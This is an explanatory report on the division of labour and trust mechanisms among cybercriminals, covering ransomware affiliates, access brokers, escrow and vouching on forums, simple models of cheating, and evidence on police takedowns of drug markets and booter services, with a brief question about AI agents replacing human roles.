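# Disrupting trust among cybercriminals who use AI agents

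## How cybercriminals divide the work

Cybercrime includes offences against computers and networks, such as hacking, and older offences, such as fraud and extortion, committed online. Most of it is a group effort. One person steals passwords, another sells access to a company's network, a third supplies the software that locks the company's files, and a fourth turns the ransom into spendable money. They have to rely on each other, even though they often know each other only by nicknames and can't go to court when a partner keeps the money. Police try to exploit this dependence, and criminals themselves damage trust when they rob their partners.

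### From lone hackers to hired services

In *Cybercrime*, a criminological survey of the field, Collier and Hutchings write that true loners are rare among hackers. They therefore call it misleading to picture the hacker as a gifted loner who built his own tools, as early researchers did. In the 1990s, researchers began to describe communities in which a small elite found flaws in software and wrote tools to exploit them, while a much larger crowd of "script kiddies" learned to use tools that others had made. A beginner could hope to work up to the elite.

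Later, some toolmakers stopped selling tools and began renting out finished services. For example, the source code of Zeus, a malicious program for stealing from bank accounts, leaked in 2011, and its sellers could no longer profit from it because anyone could copy it. Providers turned to renting out networks of computers already infected with Zeus. One provider could serve many customers from the same equipment, and customers paid less upfront and left the maintenance to the provider. "Booter" services similarly rented out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline, with subscriptions from about $5 a month.

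Collier and Hutchings guess that, outside governments and legitimate research, only a few thousand people worldwide find new security flaws. Somewhat more people turn those flaws into tools, larger groups run the infrastructure and customer service, and a great many buyers have no technical skill. Their main difficulty is finding a supplier who will deliver.

Ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can charge for the key, followed the same course. *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for RUSI, a London defence and security institute, argues that ransomware's rise in the late 2010s owed little to new techniques. Many elements of the attacks had been familiar from banking malware for nearly a decade. Criminals had changed how they did business: they targeted organisations instead of individuals, took payment in cryptocurrency, specialised,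 and built brands.

### The trades and where they meet

Criminals find each other on forums, discussion sites where they advertise, recruit, and teach and vet newcomers. Markets are more like online shops, listing drugs, stolen card details or passwords, and their managers often hold the buyer's money in escrow until both sides have delivered. Many forums and markets are on the dark web, the part of the internet that can be reached only with special software that hides where visitors and servers are. However, Collier and Hutchings place the vast majority of online crime on ordinary websites and social media. Dark web markets can still be large. Archetyp, a drug market that police closed in June 2025, had more than 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million in sales since 2020, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly review of online crime by Europol, the EU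 police agency.

Markets for stolen data supply the extortion trade. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes the supply chain. Thieves collect passwords in bulk with programs that they rent for hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, and most stolen logins sell for under $100. Access brokers, who sell entry to hacked networks, pick out the logins that belong to businesses, check that they work, estimate each company's size and wealth, and resell the best logins for thousands of dollars.

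The buyers are often affiliates, people or crews who break into victims' networks using someone else's extortion software and share the ransom with its operator. The operator is the group that runs the software and its brand. It supplies affiliates with the software and a payment site, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. The operator usually also runs a leak site, a web page where extortionists name victims and publish stolen data.

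Affiliates do most of the work, and operators compete for them. The NCSC and National Crime Agency reported that operators usually took about 45% until shortly before 2023, and that competition was pushing their share down. LockBit, for a time the world's most active ransomware service, took 20%. Qilin, the leading brand of 2025, takes 15% to 20%. Europol counted more than 120 active brands that year, so a dissatisfied affiliate had many alternatives.

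Some groups avoid the open market. Conti, which has since broken up, paid most of its attackers a salary and a commission and kept the bulk of the ransoms. Europol describes closed groups whose members have probably worked together for years, write their own software and carry out their own attacks. Such groups buy fewer services from outsiders, so they appear less often in records that police seize from others. A group that wants that protection has to find all the skills it needs among people it already trusts.

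Money launderers handle the last stage. Some run mixing services, which pool many customers' cryptocurrency and pay it out again so that the money is hard to trace. Others run exchanges that don't check who their customers are or where their money came from, or desks that swap cryptocurrency for cash. One mixing service, Cryptomixer, processed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin between 2016 and November 2025, when police shut it down.

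### One attack, from purchased access to laundered payment

Suppose a company pays a ransom of $500,000 under LockBit's terms. That is large but not extraordinary. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a US Treasury analysis of banks' reports, put the median payment in 2024 at $155,257, according to a summary in the ABA Banking Journal.

The attack starts when a broker sells an affiliate entry to the company's network, for a flat fee or a share of whatever the victim pays. In March 2026, a US court sentenced one such broker, a Russian named Aleksei Volkov, to 81 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* describes him as supplying several groups, including Yanluowang. Cyberwarzone's *Russian Initial Access Broker Pleads Guilty in US for Yanluowang Ransomware Attacks*,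 citing court papers, reports that he first charged $1,000 per network and later took a percentage. One victim paid $500,000, of which Volkov received $94,259.

When a broker sells a login to an affiliate, either can cheat the other. The broker can sell a login that no longer works, or sell the same one to a rival crew. If the broker is owed a percentage of what the victim pays, the affiliate can hide the payment or understate it. They probably don't know each other's real names, but each has the other's messages, nickname and payment address, all of which would interest the police. The broker also knows who the victim will be before the attack. A percentage deal keeps the two in contact for longer, which leaves more evidence for investigators to find.

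The affiliate next gets the software from the operator. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) accuses Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, of creating and running LockBit. Its indictment describes a "control panel", a private website where each affiliate could generate a copy of the software for a particular victim, negotiate the ransom and publish stolen files. The affiliate's crew uses that copy to take the company's data and encrypt its machines.

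The operator has the advantage here because the affiliate works on the operator's servers. The operator can lock the affiliate out halfway through and deal with the victim alone. The affiliate can harm the operator by attacking a target the operator has forbidden, which can draw the attention of several governments to the whole brand. The operator may not know at first what has happened. After the attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it.

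Operators also know far more about their affiliates than affiliates know about them. According to the indictment, Khoroshev kept lists that matched each affiliate with its victims, watched the negotiations, and in some cases demanded identity documents. *Unveiling the Fallout*, by the security company Trend Micro, noted that LockBit's registration page also had a field for the existing member who had referred a newcomer, probably as an audit trail in case of trouble. Such records help an operator keep out impostors, but they also gave British police the affiliates' victim lists and identity papers when they took over LockBit's servers in February 2024. An affiliate could tell the police little about the operator beyond a nickname and a history of chats. Operators can talk to the police too. Prosecutors allege that Khoroshev, after losing his servers, offered the police his services in return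 for the names of his competitors.

When the company finds the ransom note, it has to decide whether to trust people who have just robbed it. The attackers usually make two promises. The first is to supply a working decryption key, which the company can sometimes partly check. LockBit's site, for example, let victims decrypt a test file. The second is to delete the data they copied, which the company can't check because nobody can prove that no copy remains. A self-described LockBit member told researchers at Cisco Talos in 2020 that keeping one's word to victims was an important part of the business, but the servers that police seized in 2024 held data from victims who had paid for its deletion. Victims will evidently pay a group with a trusted brand for a promise it breaks, as long as they don't find out. The deletion promise also matters more than it used to. Europol finds many victims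 more willing to pay to keep data private than to get it back, since companies now cope better with losing their files.

Negotiation adds more people who can cheat. Some groups employ a specialist, such as Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated for the extortion group Karakurt and received 102 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced*). Victims also hire negotiators, who may be working for the attackers. Angelo Martino, a negotiator at an American incident response company, took money from attackers who used the BlackCat ransomware and told them how his employer's clients planned to bargain. He received a 70-month sentence in July 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*). The victim can also drag out the talks while it restores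 its systems from backups. It rarely knows who the attackers are, but it can give the police the chat and the payment address.

Under LockBit's rules, the company's $500,000 payment goes first to a Bitcoin wallet that the affiliate created and controls. The affiliate is then supposed to forward 20%, here $100,000, to a second wallet that the control panel has set up for that affiliate and victim, according to researchers at the security company Gen Digital. The affiliate keeps $400,000. If it had bought its access on the terms that Volkov got for his $500,000 case, it would owe the broker $94,259 and have $305,741 left before laundering costs.

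Whoever collects the ransom first can steal the other's share. An affiliate that collects first can keep the operator's $100,000, and the operator can do little except expel it, even though it has read the negotiation and knows the price. If the operator collects first, the affiliate can lose everything. BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, reportedly denied an affiliate a $22 million payment shortly before it closed in March 2024. LockBit let affiliates collect first, and a joint government advisory on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists this among the ways it attracted them. Affiliates seem mostly to have paid LockBit its share, if the indictment is right that victims paid about $500 million in all and Khoroshev received about $100 million of it. However, prosecutors may have calculated one figure from the other.

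Bitcoin's ledger is public, so an investigator who learns one of these addresses can see how the money is split. The affiliate therefore needs a launderer. It sends its share through a mixing service or a chain of exchanges and hopes to get most of it back in a form it can spend. The launderer can keep the deposit with little risk that the affiliate will complain to the police. A launderer's records can also endanger customers, because they may link the deposited coins to the account or person that received the laundered money. When police shut down Cryptomixer, they seized more than 12 terabytes of data.

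In real attacks, one person can fill several of these roles, as the NCSC and National Crime Agency point out. Maksim Silnikau, who was sentenced to 16 years in the United States in 2026 for running the Ransom Cartel service, supplied his recruits with stolen logins and network access himself, according to prosecutors cited in The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*. An affiliate who gets access from the operator has no broker who could cheat them or inform on them, but depends more on the operator.

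### Breaking the chain

In a takedown, authorities seize or shut down servers, domains or accounts that a criminal service needs. In an exit scam, the managers of a criminal service suddenly close it and keep the money they held for others. In an infiltration, police or researchers covertly gain access to a criminal group or platform through accounts, servers or informants. Displacement occurs when offenders move to another service after theirs has closed. Collier and Hutchings give a possible example from 2013, when US authorities shut down the digital currency company Liberty Reserve and Bitcoin use on an online black market rose.

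Displacement is a persistent weakness of takedowns, because criminals who still trust each other can rent new servers. Trust-based disruption tries to make criminals unwilling to deal with each other, rather than only removing their equipment. It can target the handovers in the attack above, where one party must send money, share a login or reveal something about itself before it knows whether the other will keep the deal.

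AI agents could change the number of those handovers. An agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text and computer code, connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In its 2026 review, Europol still called the use of agents in online fraud a developing driver of crime. An affiliate whose software can do the work of a broker, a negotiator or a fellow crew member has fewer people to pay and fewer who could betray it. The affiliate still needs to make the victim believe its promises, get the money out, obtain the AI model from somebody and run it somewhere. The question for this report is what happens to trust-based disruption when software does part of the affiliate's work.

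## How criminals build trust without courts

Street criminals can't sue a partner who cheats them, but they can often find him. In *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus (2012) points out that online anonymity makes it hard to judge a stranger's honesty or to retaliate. Cybercriminals nevertheless collaborate widely.

Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) studies the signals that criminals use to recognise and reassure each other. A signal is anything people display on purpose to change what others believe about them. His central question, which Lusthaus takes up in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), is when to believe a signal from someone who would gain by faking it. The usual answer is to believe it when copying it would not be worth it for a cheat.

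Signals that take little effort to send are weaker. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (Balakrishnan and Grinberg, 2025) studied 2,653 sellers on Agora, a dark web drug market, in 2014 and 2015. Some advertised that they used PGP, a program for encrypting messages, which anyone can claim in a listing. The claim marked a seller as a professional, but it didn't predict success on its own once the researchers had allowed for other differences, such as the range of drugs on offer.

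### Why open markets fill with cheats

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. Suppose cars are worth between nothing and $1,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car could sell at a price that suits both sides. But they can't, and at a price of $600, only owners who value their cars at less than $600 will sell. Those cars are worth $300 to their owners on average, so buyers value a typical one at $450 and refuse to pay $600. If the price falls to $450, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and buyers again value a typical car at less than the price. This happens at any price, so no cars sell.

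In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued that buyers in the open chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers couldn't tell which sellers were "rippers", who take payment and deliver nothing. Even a genuine bank login is worth little if the seller has also sold it to ten other people, and he can't prove that he hasn't. One seller promised "you can trust me 100%", but a ripper could make the same promise. Anyone accused of cheating could change nickname for free and start again. In an earlier study that Herley and Florêncio cite, 22% of the card numbers on one channel failed an arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass.

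Herley and Florêncio treat the risk of being cheated by a ripper as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card number costs $3.50 and yields $35 of fraud if it is genuine. If buyers insist on doubling their money on average, that price makes sense only if rippers supply 80% of the numbers. Out of 1,000 sales, the sellers who deliver collect $700 and the rippers $2,800. The 80% shows how cheating could explain such low prices, but it doesn't measure how common cheating was. To get the $35, Herley and Florêncio assumed that banks stop 90% of attempted fraud, and none of the studies behind their argument had recorded a completed sale. They do give a reason to expect a high rate of cheating. Rippers compete with each other, so each takes what he can, even if all of them would earn more by leaving some honest trade in the market.

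Some people still had reasons to use the channels. Newcomers knew nobody, and others had stolen data that they couldn't turn into money themselves. A few were looking for a partner, and those who found a reliable one had good reason to return to that person instead of trying another stranger. Herley and Florêncio conclude that this produces an upper tier of gangs and alliances, which deal among themselves, pay no ripper tax and take most of the profit, and a lower tier of beginners and the people who rob them. They use this division to explain how crime can be profitable if its open markets barely work. The closed ransomware groups that Europol describes fit this explanation well.

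However, the channels had little to protect buyers beyond lists of alleged rippers. Forums have since offered much more protection, so the lemons argument applies to them only to the extent that cheats can get around their defences.

### What each device costs to fake

The most basic evidence of honesty is a history of honest deals. Lusthaus interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries over seven years. One of the former cybercriminals, an Eastern European he calls Ivan, explained that a partner who has completed a few deals is unlikely to vanish after the next, because he'll make more by carrying on. Forums make such histories visible to strangers by showing when each member joined and how often he has posted. A cheat who ruins his pseudonym's reputation has to spend years building another, unless he can buy someone else's. A member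 of Darkode, an invitation-only hacking forum that police closed in 2015, mentioned in a complaint that he had sold another member a VIP account on a different forum for $20.

Ratings are quicker to read than a long history and easier to fake. A few friends can praise each other, and a cheat can create fake accounts to praise himself, which is known as a Sybil attack. Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2016), in *The ecology of trust among hackers*, analysed 449,478 ratings of 29,985 members of Hackforums, a large open forum, over 27 months. Only 2.4% of members took part in 75% of the exchanges, so most members' scores held little information. Beginners were also 2.81 times as likely as administrators to report good outcomes, and the system didn't stop trust from declining as the forum grew quickly. Scott, a former North American cybercriminal, told Lusthaus that he read the written reviews and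 looked for praise from people he already knew and trusted. To fool him, a cheat would have had to satisfy those particular people, which is much harder than getting good ratings from strangers or fake accounts.

Vouching turns Scott's habit into a rule. Closed forums commonly require two existing members to recommend a newcomer, and if he cheats, some forums expel his sponsors or make them repay his victims. A cheat must then find accomplices willing to lose their accounts, or behave well long enough to deceive honest sponsors. Darkode required only one sponsor but had several ranks, so new members had to earn further trust after joining. When a well-known criminal who used the name J.P. Morgan applied, the administrators let him break some of the published rules despite members' objections, evidently because of his reputation elsewhere.

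Criminals can use money to establish trust when they have no acquaintances to vouch for them. Some forums charge an entry fee, sometimes as little as $100. Lusthaus thinks even this may keep out inexperienced teenagers, as well as security researchers whose employers forbid them to pay criminals, but undercover police could presumably afford it. A fee also makes it slightly more expensive to come back after a ban. A deposit gives stronger protection, because the seller leaves money with the forum and forfeits it if he cheats. But it deters only thefts smaller than the deposit, and the seller has to trust whoever holds it.

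Escrow deals with the problem of who goes first. Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, retell a story from Gambetta's earlier work on the Sicilian Mafia. A cattle breeder explained that he and the butcher each knew the other wanted to cheat, so they both paid a third man a percentage to make them agree. Online guarantors charge about 3% to 5%. In Scott's example, a buyer who wants a $30,000 database of stolen card data sends the money to a forum administrator. Once the buyer confirms that the data has arrived, the administrator passes the money to the seller, minus a fee of perhaps $1,500. A seller can still cheat by delivering genuine data that he has also sold to others, since the guarantor can't check for copies.

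The guarantor could run off with the money. His main reason not to is his reputation, which takes many years to build and which his whole business depends on. A Ukrainian security professional told Lusthaus that theft by a guarantor is very rare and would be like a "nuclear explosion". Such theft seems rarer on hacking forums than in online drug markets, whose managers have run off with their customers' money fairly often.

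If a deal goes wrong, the forum can hold a trial. On Russian-speaking forums, the arbitrator is often an independent specialist who works across several sites. Both sides post their chat logs, witnesses join in, and the arbitrator may log into the disputed malware to see whether it works. He then usually expels the guilty party. English-language forums tend to have their own administrators arbitrate. Accusations are easy to make and chat logs are easy to edit, so competitors can slander each other. Darkode's administrators told members to complain only if they had proof.

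Blacklists warn other members about cheats, but they list nicknames, and a cheat can get a new one. One Darkode member faced six complaints under five linked identities. Other members often recognised returning cheats, but a banned cheat seldom loses much more than the reputation attached to his old name. Some criminals try harsher penalties, such as knocking the offender's computers offline, publishing his real name, or making a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to his home. The last two require the victim of the fraud to know the cheat's real identity.

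Compromising information can also serve as a guarantee in advance, which Gambetta covers in a chapter called "Information as Hostage". If two criminals each know something that could send the other to prison, both have a reason to keep their word, even if they don't like or trust each other. A cheat can hand over a false secret, such as a forged passport, so the recipient has to check it. LockBit's operator gained this kind of hold over affiliates by demanding their identity documents, but they had nothing comparable on him. Shared secrets make cheating less likely but, unlike the other devices, they increase the damage if an outsider gets in.

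### Does a closed door help?

Darkode is a good test of Herley and Florêncio's two tiers, because it used most of these devices and somebody leaked its discussions in 2013. Dupont, Côté and colleagues studied how 344 would-be members introduced themselves, and reported in *Darkode* (2017) that trust "remained elusive" despite the vetting. The vetting may have been less strict than it looked. Lusthaus reports from the same research that about 95% of applications with a known outcome succeeded, although he suggests this was because applicants generally had to be invited first, often by an administrator.

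Dupont and Lusthaus then examined the section where members reported cheats and found 160 disputes over about four years on a forum with 348 profiles. By their estimate, 28.4% of members had made a complaint and 21.6% had been the target of one. Members accused sellers in at least 57.6% of cases and buyers in 7.5%. The most common complaint was that a seller had taken payment and delivered nothing, as expected when buyers usually pay first. The sums in dispute were surprisingly small, and only 23.1% of disputes reached a clear outcome.

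Nearly 84% of complaints concerned guests, who had only temporary access, or people whose status the researchers couldn't establish. Administrators and members of the highest ordinary rank together drew under 3%. Some victims may have been afraid to accuse an administrator, but the gap is so wide that fear probably doesn't explain all of it. The rate of cheating can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many deals went smoothly or how many complaints members settled in private.

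Herley and Florêncio therefore seem to be right about the core of a closed forum, where people who have dealt with each other for years escape most of the cheating, but too optimistic about the forum as a whole. A forum needs new members to replace those who leave or go to prison, and every newcomer brings back some of the uncertainty of the open market.

### When honesty pays

A simple model shows why Ivan's partners kept their word, and when they might have stopped. The numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a criminal earns v from each honest deal. If he cheats, he earns g once and his partner never deals with him again. After each deal, the chance of another is d. An honest criminal can then expect to earn v from this deal, dv from the next, d²v from the one after, and so on, which adds up to v/(1 − d). Honesty pays if

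v/(1 − d) ≥ g.

Suppose v is 10 and g is 50. If d is 0.9, the relationship will last ten deals on average and honesty is worth 100 to the criminal, twice what he would get by cheating. If d is 0.7, honesty is worth only 33, so he does better by cheating. The tipping point is 0.8. His choice changes because he expects less future business, even though his character and the size of the prize stay the same.

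That expectation is often poor. Balakrishnan and Grinberg cite earlier research in which almost 45% of sellers on Silk Road, the first well-known dark web drug market, were active for less than 30 days. This figure doesn't give d directly, since a busy seller can complete many deals in a month, but a buyer would be unwise to count on a new seller staying for long.

Each device changes part of the formula. With ratings and blacklists, a seller who cheats one customer risks losing all his future customers, which raises the value of staying honest. Escrow lowers g, because a seller can't collect without delivering something. A deposit reduces g by the amount he forfeits, so at d = 0.7 a deposit of 17 would be enough to keep him honest. But if he can return at once under a new name, he can collect g again and again. Entry fees and vouching matter mainly because they make that return slow or expensive.

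In the model, a long record of small honest deals is also weak evidence that a criminal will be honest in a large one. With d at 0.9, honesty is worth 100, so even a criminal who has behaved well for years gains more by stealing 150. For BlackCat's operators, who reportedly kept an affiliate's payment just before shutting down, g was very large and d was close to zero.

### Whether to deal at all

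A criminal has an earlier decision to make, which is whether to approach the partner in the first place. He may lose his money, and he may also lose his freedom. Let q be the chance that the partner exposes him to the police and L what that would cost him. Let s be the chance that the partner cheats him, and K the stake he would lose. If exposure and cheating are separate outcomes, the deal goes well with probability 1 − q − s, and he should go ahead only if

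(1 − q − s)v − qL − sK > 0.

With illustrative values of v = 10, L = 500, s = 0.1 and K = 5, a deal with a 1% chance of exposure is worth 8.9 − 5 − 0.5, or 3.4. At 2%, it is worth 8.8 − 10 − 0.5, a loss of 1.7. The deal breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 1.7%, or one in 60.

He can tolerate a much higher risk of being cheated. With q at 1%, the chance of being cheated would have to rise from 10% to about 33% before he stayed away. The difference arises because the example sets L, his loss if exposed, at a hundred times K, his loss if robbed. If the stake were bigger, with K at 50 instead of 5, he would lose 1.1 on average even with q at 1%, and he would need escrow or a partner he knew better.

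A takedown mainly lowers d, because it removes the place where two partners expected to meet again and the ratings they had earned there. As d falls, more people find it worthwhile to cheat, so s rises for everyone who deals with them. But d can stay almost unchanged if the same people move elsewhere and soon recognise each other. Seized servers can also raise q if they contain records that identify people.

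An exit scam increases s and K. Money in escrow that seemed safe turns out to have been part of the stake. The first formula also applies to the managers. Their g is everything they are holding for other people, so it grows with the market's success. Customers who suspect that the managers are about to leave have good reason to leave first.

Infiltration raises q, and it can also raise L if the infiltrator obtains real names or evidence of more crimes. In the example, the deal stops being worthwhile if criminals believe that one partner in 50 will expose them instead of one in 100, so police don't need to be behind many accounts. Criminals can respond by charging more, though. At q = 2%, raising v from 10 to 12 is just enough to make the deal worthwhile again, so fear of infiltration may raise prices before it shrinks the market much.

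The model leaves out a good deal. Friends may stay honest even when d is low. Lusthaus (2018), in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, drew on interviews with former cybercriminals and found that meeting offline can help them cooperate, which he calls somewhat counterintuitive for people who could stay anonymous. Someone who knows where his partner lives can also retaliate in ways beyond ending the relationship. Some criminals also value status, so an administrator who enjoys running a respected forum may pass up a theft that the formula predicts. A shared language makes it easier to judge a stranger and check his story, so s varies between pairs.

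The model's most serious omission is probably poor information, because it assumes that people know when someone has cheated them, and often they don't. In 2012 a Darkode member complained that a seller called Arkham had taken a couple of hundred dollars, supplied something broken and then kept disappearing. Two members replied that Arkham had been arrested, and another suggested that he might be dead. The buyer asked the administrators to disable the account as a precaution, but he still couldn't tell whether Arkham had cheated him, had been unlucky, or might now be talking to the police. Criminals have to guess at q and s from episodes like this. A false rumour can therefore frighten them away from a safe partner, and a real informant can do them a lot of harm before anyone's estimate of q changes.

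## What takedowns do to a criminal market

When a whole market goes offline, its users, like Arkham's customer, cannot tell whether the site has broken down, the managers have run off with the money, or the police have seized it. Archetyp's users found out on 16 June 2025, when a police banner appeared on its homepage, according to *An archetypal drug market*, an account by GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime.

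A takedown immediately stops sellers from taking orders through the site and cuts buyers off from sellers they knew only there. Many people also lose money, because the market was holding their escrow payments or earnings they hadn't yet withdrawn. Sellers lose their ratings, and the police may now have a copy of everyone's messages and orders.

Some users then open an account on a rival market, some deal privately with people they already know, and some give up. Meanwhile, managers who are still free can rent new servers, register a new web address and ask their customers to come back.

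If a takedown destroys only equipment, trade should move to untouched rival sites, and customers should return when the seized site reopens. If it also destroys trust, the rivals should lose business too. Buyers should stick to sellers they know, sellers should charge more for the risk, and some customers should avoid the reopened site even though they know its address. In the earlier model, lost equipment briefly lowers d, the chance of another deal, while lost trust raises s and q, the perceived risks of being cheated and of being exposed.

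Researchers can't tell from a fall in total sales whether people are afraid or just can't find the shop. They need to compare seized sites with untouched ones and, ideally, follow the same people as they move from seized sites to untouched ones.

### How quickly trade comes back

*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used Bitcoin's public ledger to follow 31 markets, most of them selling drugs, between June 2011 and July 2019. Twenty-four closed. Managers ran exit scams at 12, police raided nine, and managers voluntarily shut the other three.

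The ledger records payments between addresses, and one person can create any number of addresses. So the analysis company Chainalysis grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same user, for instance because a single payment drew on several of them. It then identified the groups that belonged to markets. The resulting dataset has 133 million transactions among more than 38 million users, about 8.4 million of whom had dealt directly with a market. Chainalysis left out addresses it wasn't sure about, so some trade is missing.

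After each closure, trade across all the markets fell and then recovered in an average of nine days. The median was three days, so recovery must have taken much longer after a few closures. Total trade grew from 2014 until late 2018 despite repeated closures, and then began to decline.

Operation Onymous seems to have done longer-lasting damage. In November 2014, police in 16 European countries and the United States closed several drug markets and arrested 17 people, including the administrator of Silk Road 2. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied three of the closed markets and two that survived, Agora and Evolution. They used an independent researcher's copies of the sites, which covered 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. They estimated sales from the number of feedback comments, because buyers usually leave feedback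 after a purchase.

Sales fell for nine weeks, then rebounded. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated that sales were about twice their earlier level two months after the operation. The number of active sellers had almost recovered within a month, but weekly sign-ups by new sellers took about two months to recover.

Agora and Evolution lost sellers and sales too, which is the best evidence in the study that Operation Onymous damaged trust. Both still had their servers and about as many listings as before, and three of their competitors had just disappeared, so they should have gained business straight away. Buyers also concentrated their purchases on fewer sellers, presumably ones they considered safer.

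Prices didn't rise, though, which is odd if sellers felt they were in more danger. Those who stayed may not have been frightened, or competition may have stopped them from charging more. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also suggest that sellers may have kept their prices the same but sent weaker or smaller packages. That would raise the real price without changing the listed one, and give buyers another reason to distrust sellers.

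The copies of the sites were incomplete by an unknown amount, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on broad trends and didn't run a formal statistical test. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which did use a formal test, covered 39 markets and found 627 fewer sellers after Onymous and 910 fewer after Evolution closed in an exit scam the following year. However, Evolution was the largest market at the time, so more sellers had something to lose.

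Nine days and nine weeks are very different recovery times, even allowing for one being an average over many closures. They may differ partly because ElBahrawy and colleagues counted dollars while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted comments. A buyer who spends $5,000 and one who spends $50 may each leave one comment, so if the big spenders return first, total spending recovers before the number of purchases does.

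### Who moves and who disappears

Bigger spenders seem more likely to move to another market. ElBahrawy and colleagues counted users as migrants if they started trading on another existing market only after their own had closed. The median migrant had exchanged about $3,883 across all observed transactions, ten times as much as the median user who didn't migrate. The gap was smaller for trade with the closed market alone, where the median was $263 for migrants and $74 for other users.

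Migrants also tended to go to the same market, usually the one with the most trade. In the first week after a closure, one market took in about 66% of them on average, and its share of all trade more than doubled to 27% within about six days. This happened whether police or managers had closed the old market. The largest surviving market was the obvious meeting place, so users didn't have to agree on one. That keeps d high, since two partners who lose touch can each guess where the other will go.

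ElBahrawy and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of regular users migrate. They base this on the number of people active on a given day who had also been active in the previous week. Five days after a closure, that number was still at 85% of its level on the day of closure. But it seems to include customers of the markets that stayed open, who had no need to move, so the true share of migrants could be well below 85%.

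Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found almost the opposite among sellers. Of those who had sold only on the markets that Onymous closed, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. By comparison, 81% of the sellers who had sold only on the surviving markets were still there after 12 weeks.

However, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni recognised sellers by their names. They allowed for small changes in spelling, but a seller would look as if he had quit if he took a completely new name, moved to a smaller market or went back to selling on the street. The ledger study could still follow a renamed seller as long as he used the same Bitcoin wallet.

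A seller who thinks police have his old messages has good reason to change his name, but he then loses his ratings and has to earn buyers' trust again. If most of the missing 92% did this, Onymous destroyed many sellers' reputations without removing many sellers from the market. If most of them quit, others must have replaced them quickly, because the total number of sellers recovered.

### The campaign against booters

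The most detailed evidence on takedowns comes from booters, also called DDoS-for-hire services, which rent out distributed denial-of-service attacks. Unlimited use costs about $20 a month, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online school exam or knock an opponent out of a game. Many customers have wrongly believed that using a booter is legal.

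Police seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary of research by several European network companies and universities, reports that one of the sites was back among the world's million most visited within three days. Its owner had registered a spare address beforehand. The researchers saw less traffic going to the outside machines that booters misuse to magnify attacks, but no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims. Other researchers, who counted attacks differently, found a fall that lasted only a few weeks.

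In the next, much larger campaign, authorities seized the sites of 48 booters on 14 December 2022, about half of those then operating, and US prosecutors charged six people. Authorities seized another 11 in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had unusually good access because some of them were helping the police. They had tested and ranked the booters in advance, and they hosted the warning page that people saw when they tried to visit a seized site.

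That page recorded 2.7 million visits up to July 2023, nearly a third of them by bots. For sites that the police didn't control, the researchers used traffic estimates from the company Similarweb. They also collected 34,438 messages from booters' Telegram channels and 1,704 posts from Hackforums. To count attacks, they used two years of data from four sources: two networks of decoy machines called Hopscotch and AmpPot, the security company Netscout, and the totals that 207 booters advertised on their own sites.

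The two rounds of seizures went very differently.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Fell by 20–40% for up to six weeks | No significant change |

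The operators who came back in December were evidently more determined, and by May they had practice. They took longer to return overall, but they could reopen about two hours after getting a new address.

### How large was the fall?

Attacks rise and fall with school holidays and for many other reasons, so Vu and colleagues had to estimate how many there would have been without the seizures. In simplified form, their model is

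log(expected attacks per week) = trend + season + βT,

where T is 1 during the weeks when the takedown might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The number β measures how far attacks departed from the usual pattern in those weeks. For December 2022, the Hopscotch data gave a β of about −0.50. Attacks therefore ran at e^−0.50, or 61%, of the expected level, which is a fall of 39%.

The same calculation gives falls of about 43% for AmpPot, 16% for the attack type in Netscout's data that booters sell most often, and 13% for the booters' own totals. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20% to 40%, but the sources vary more than that. Each estimate is also uncertain. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 3% to 62%.

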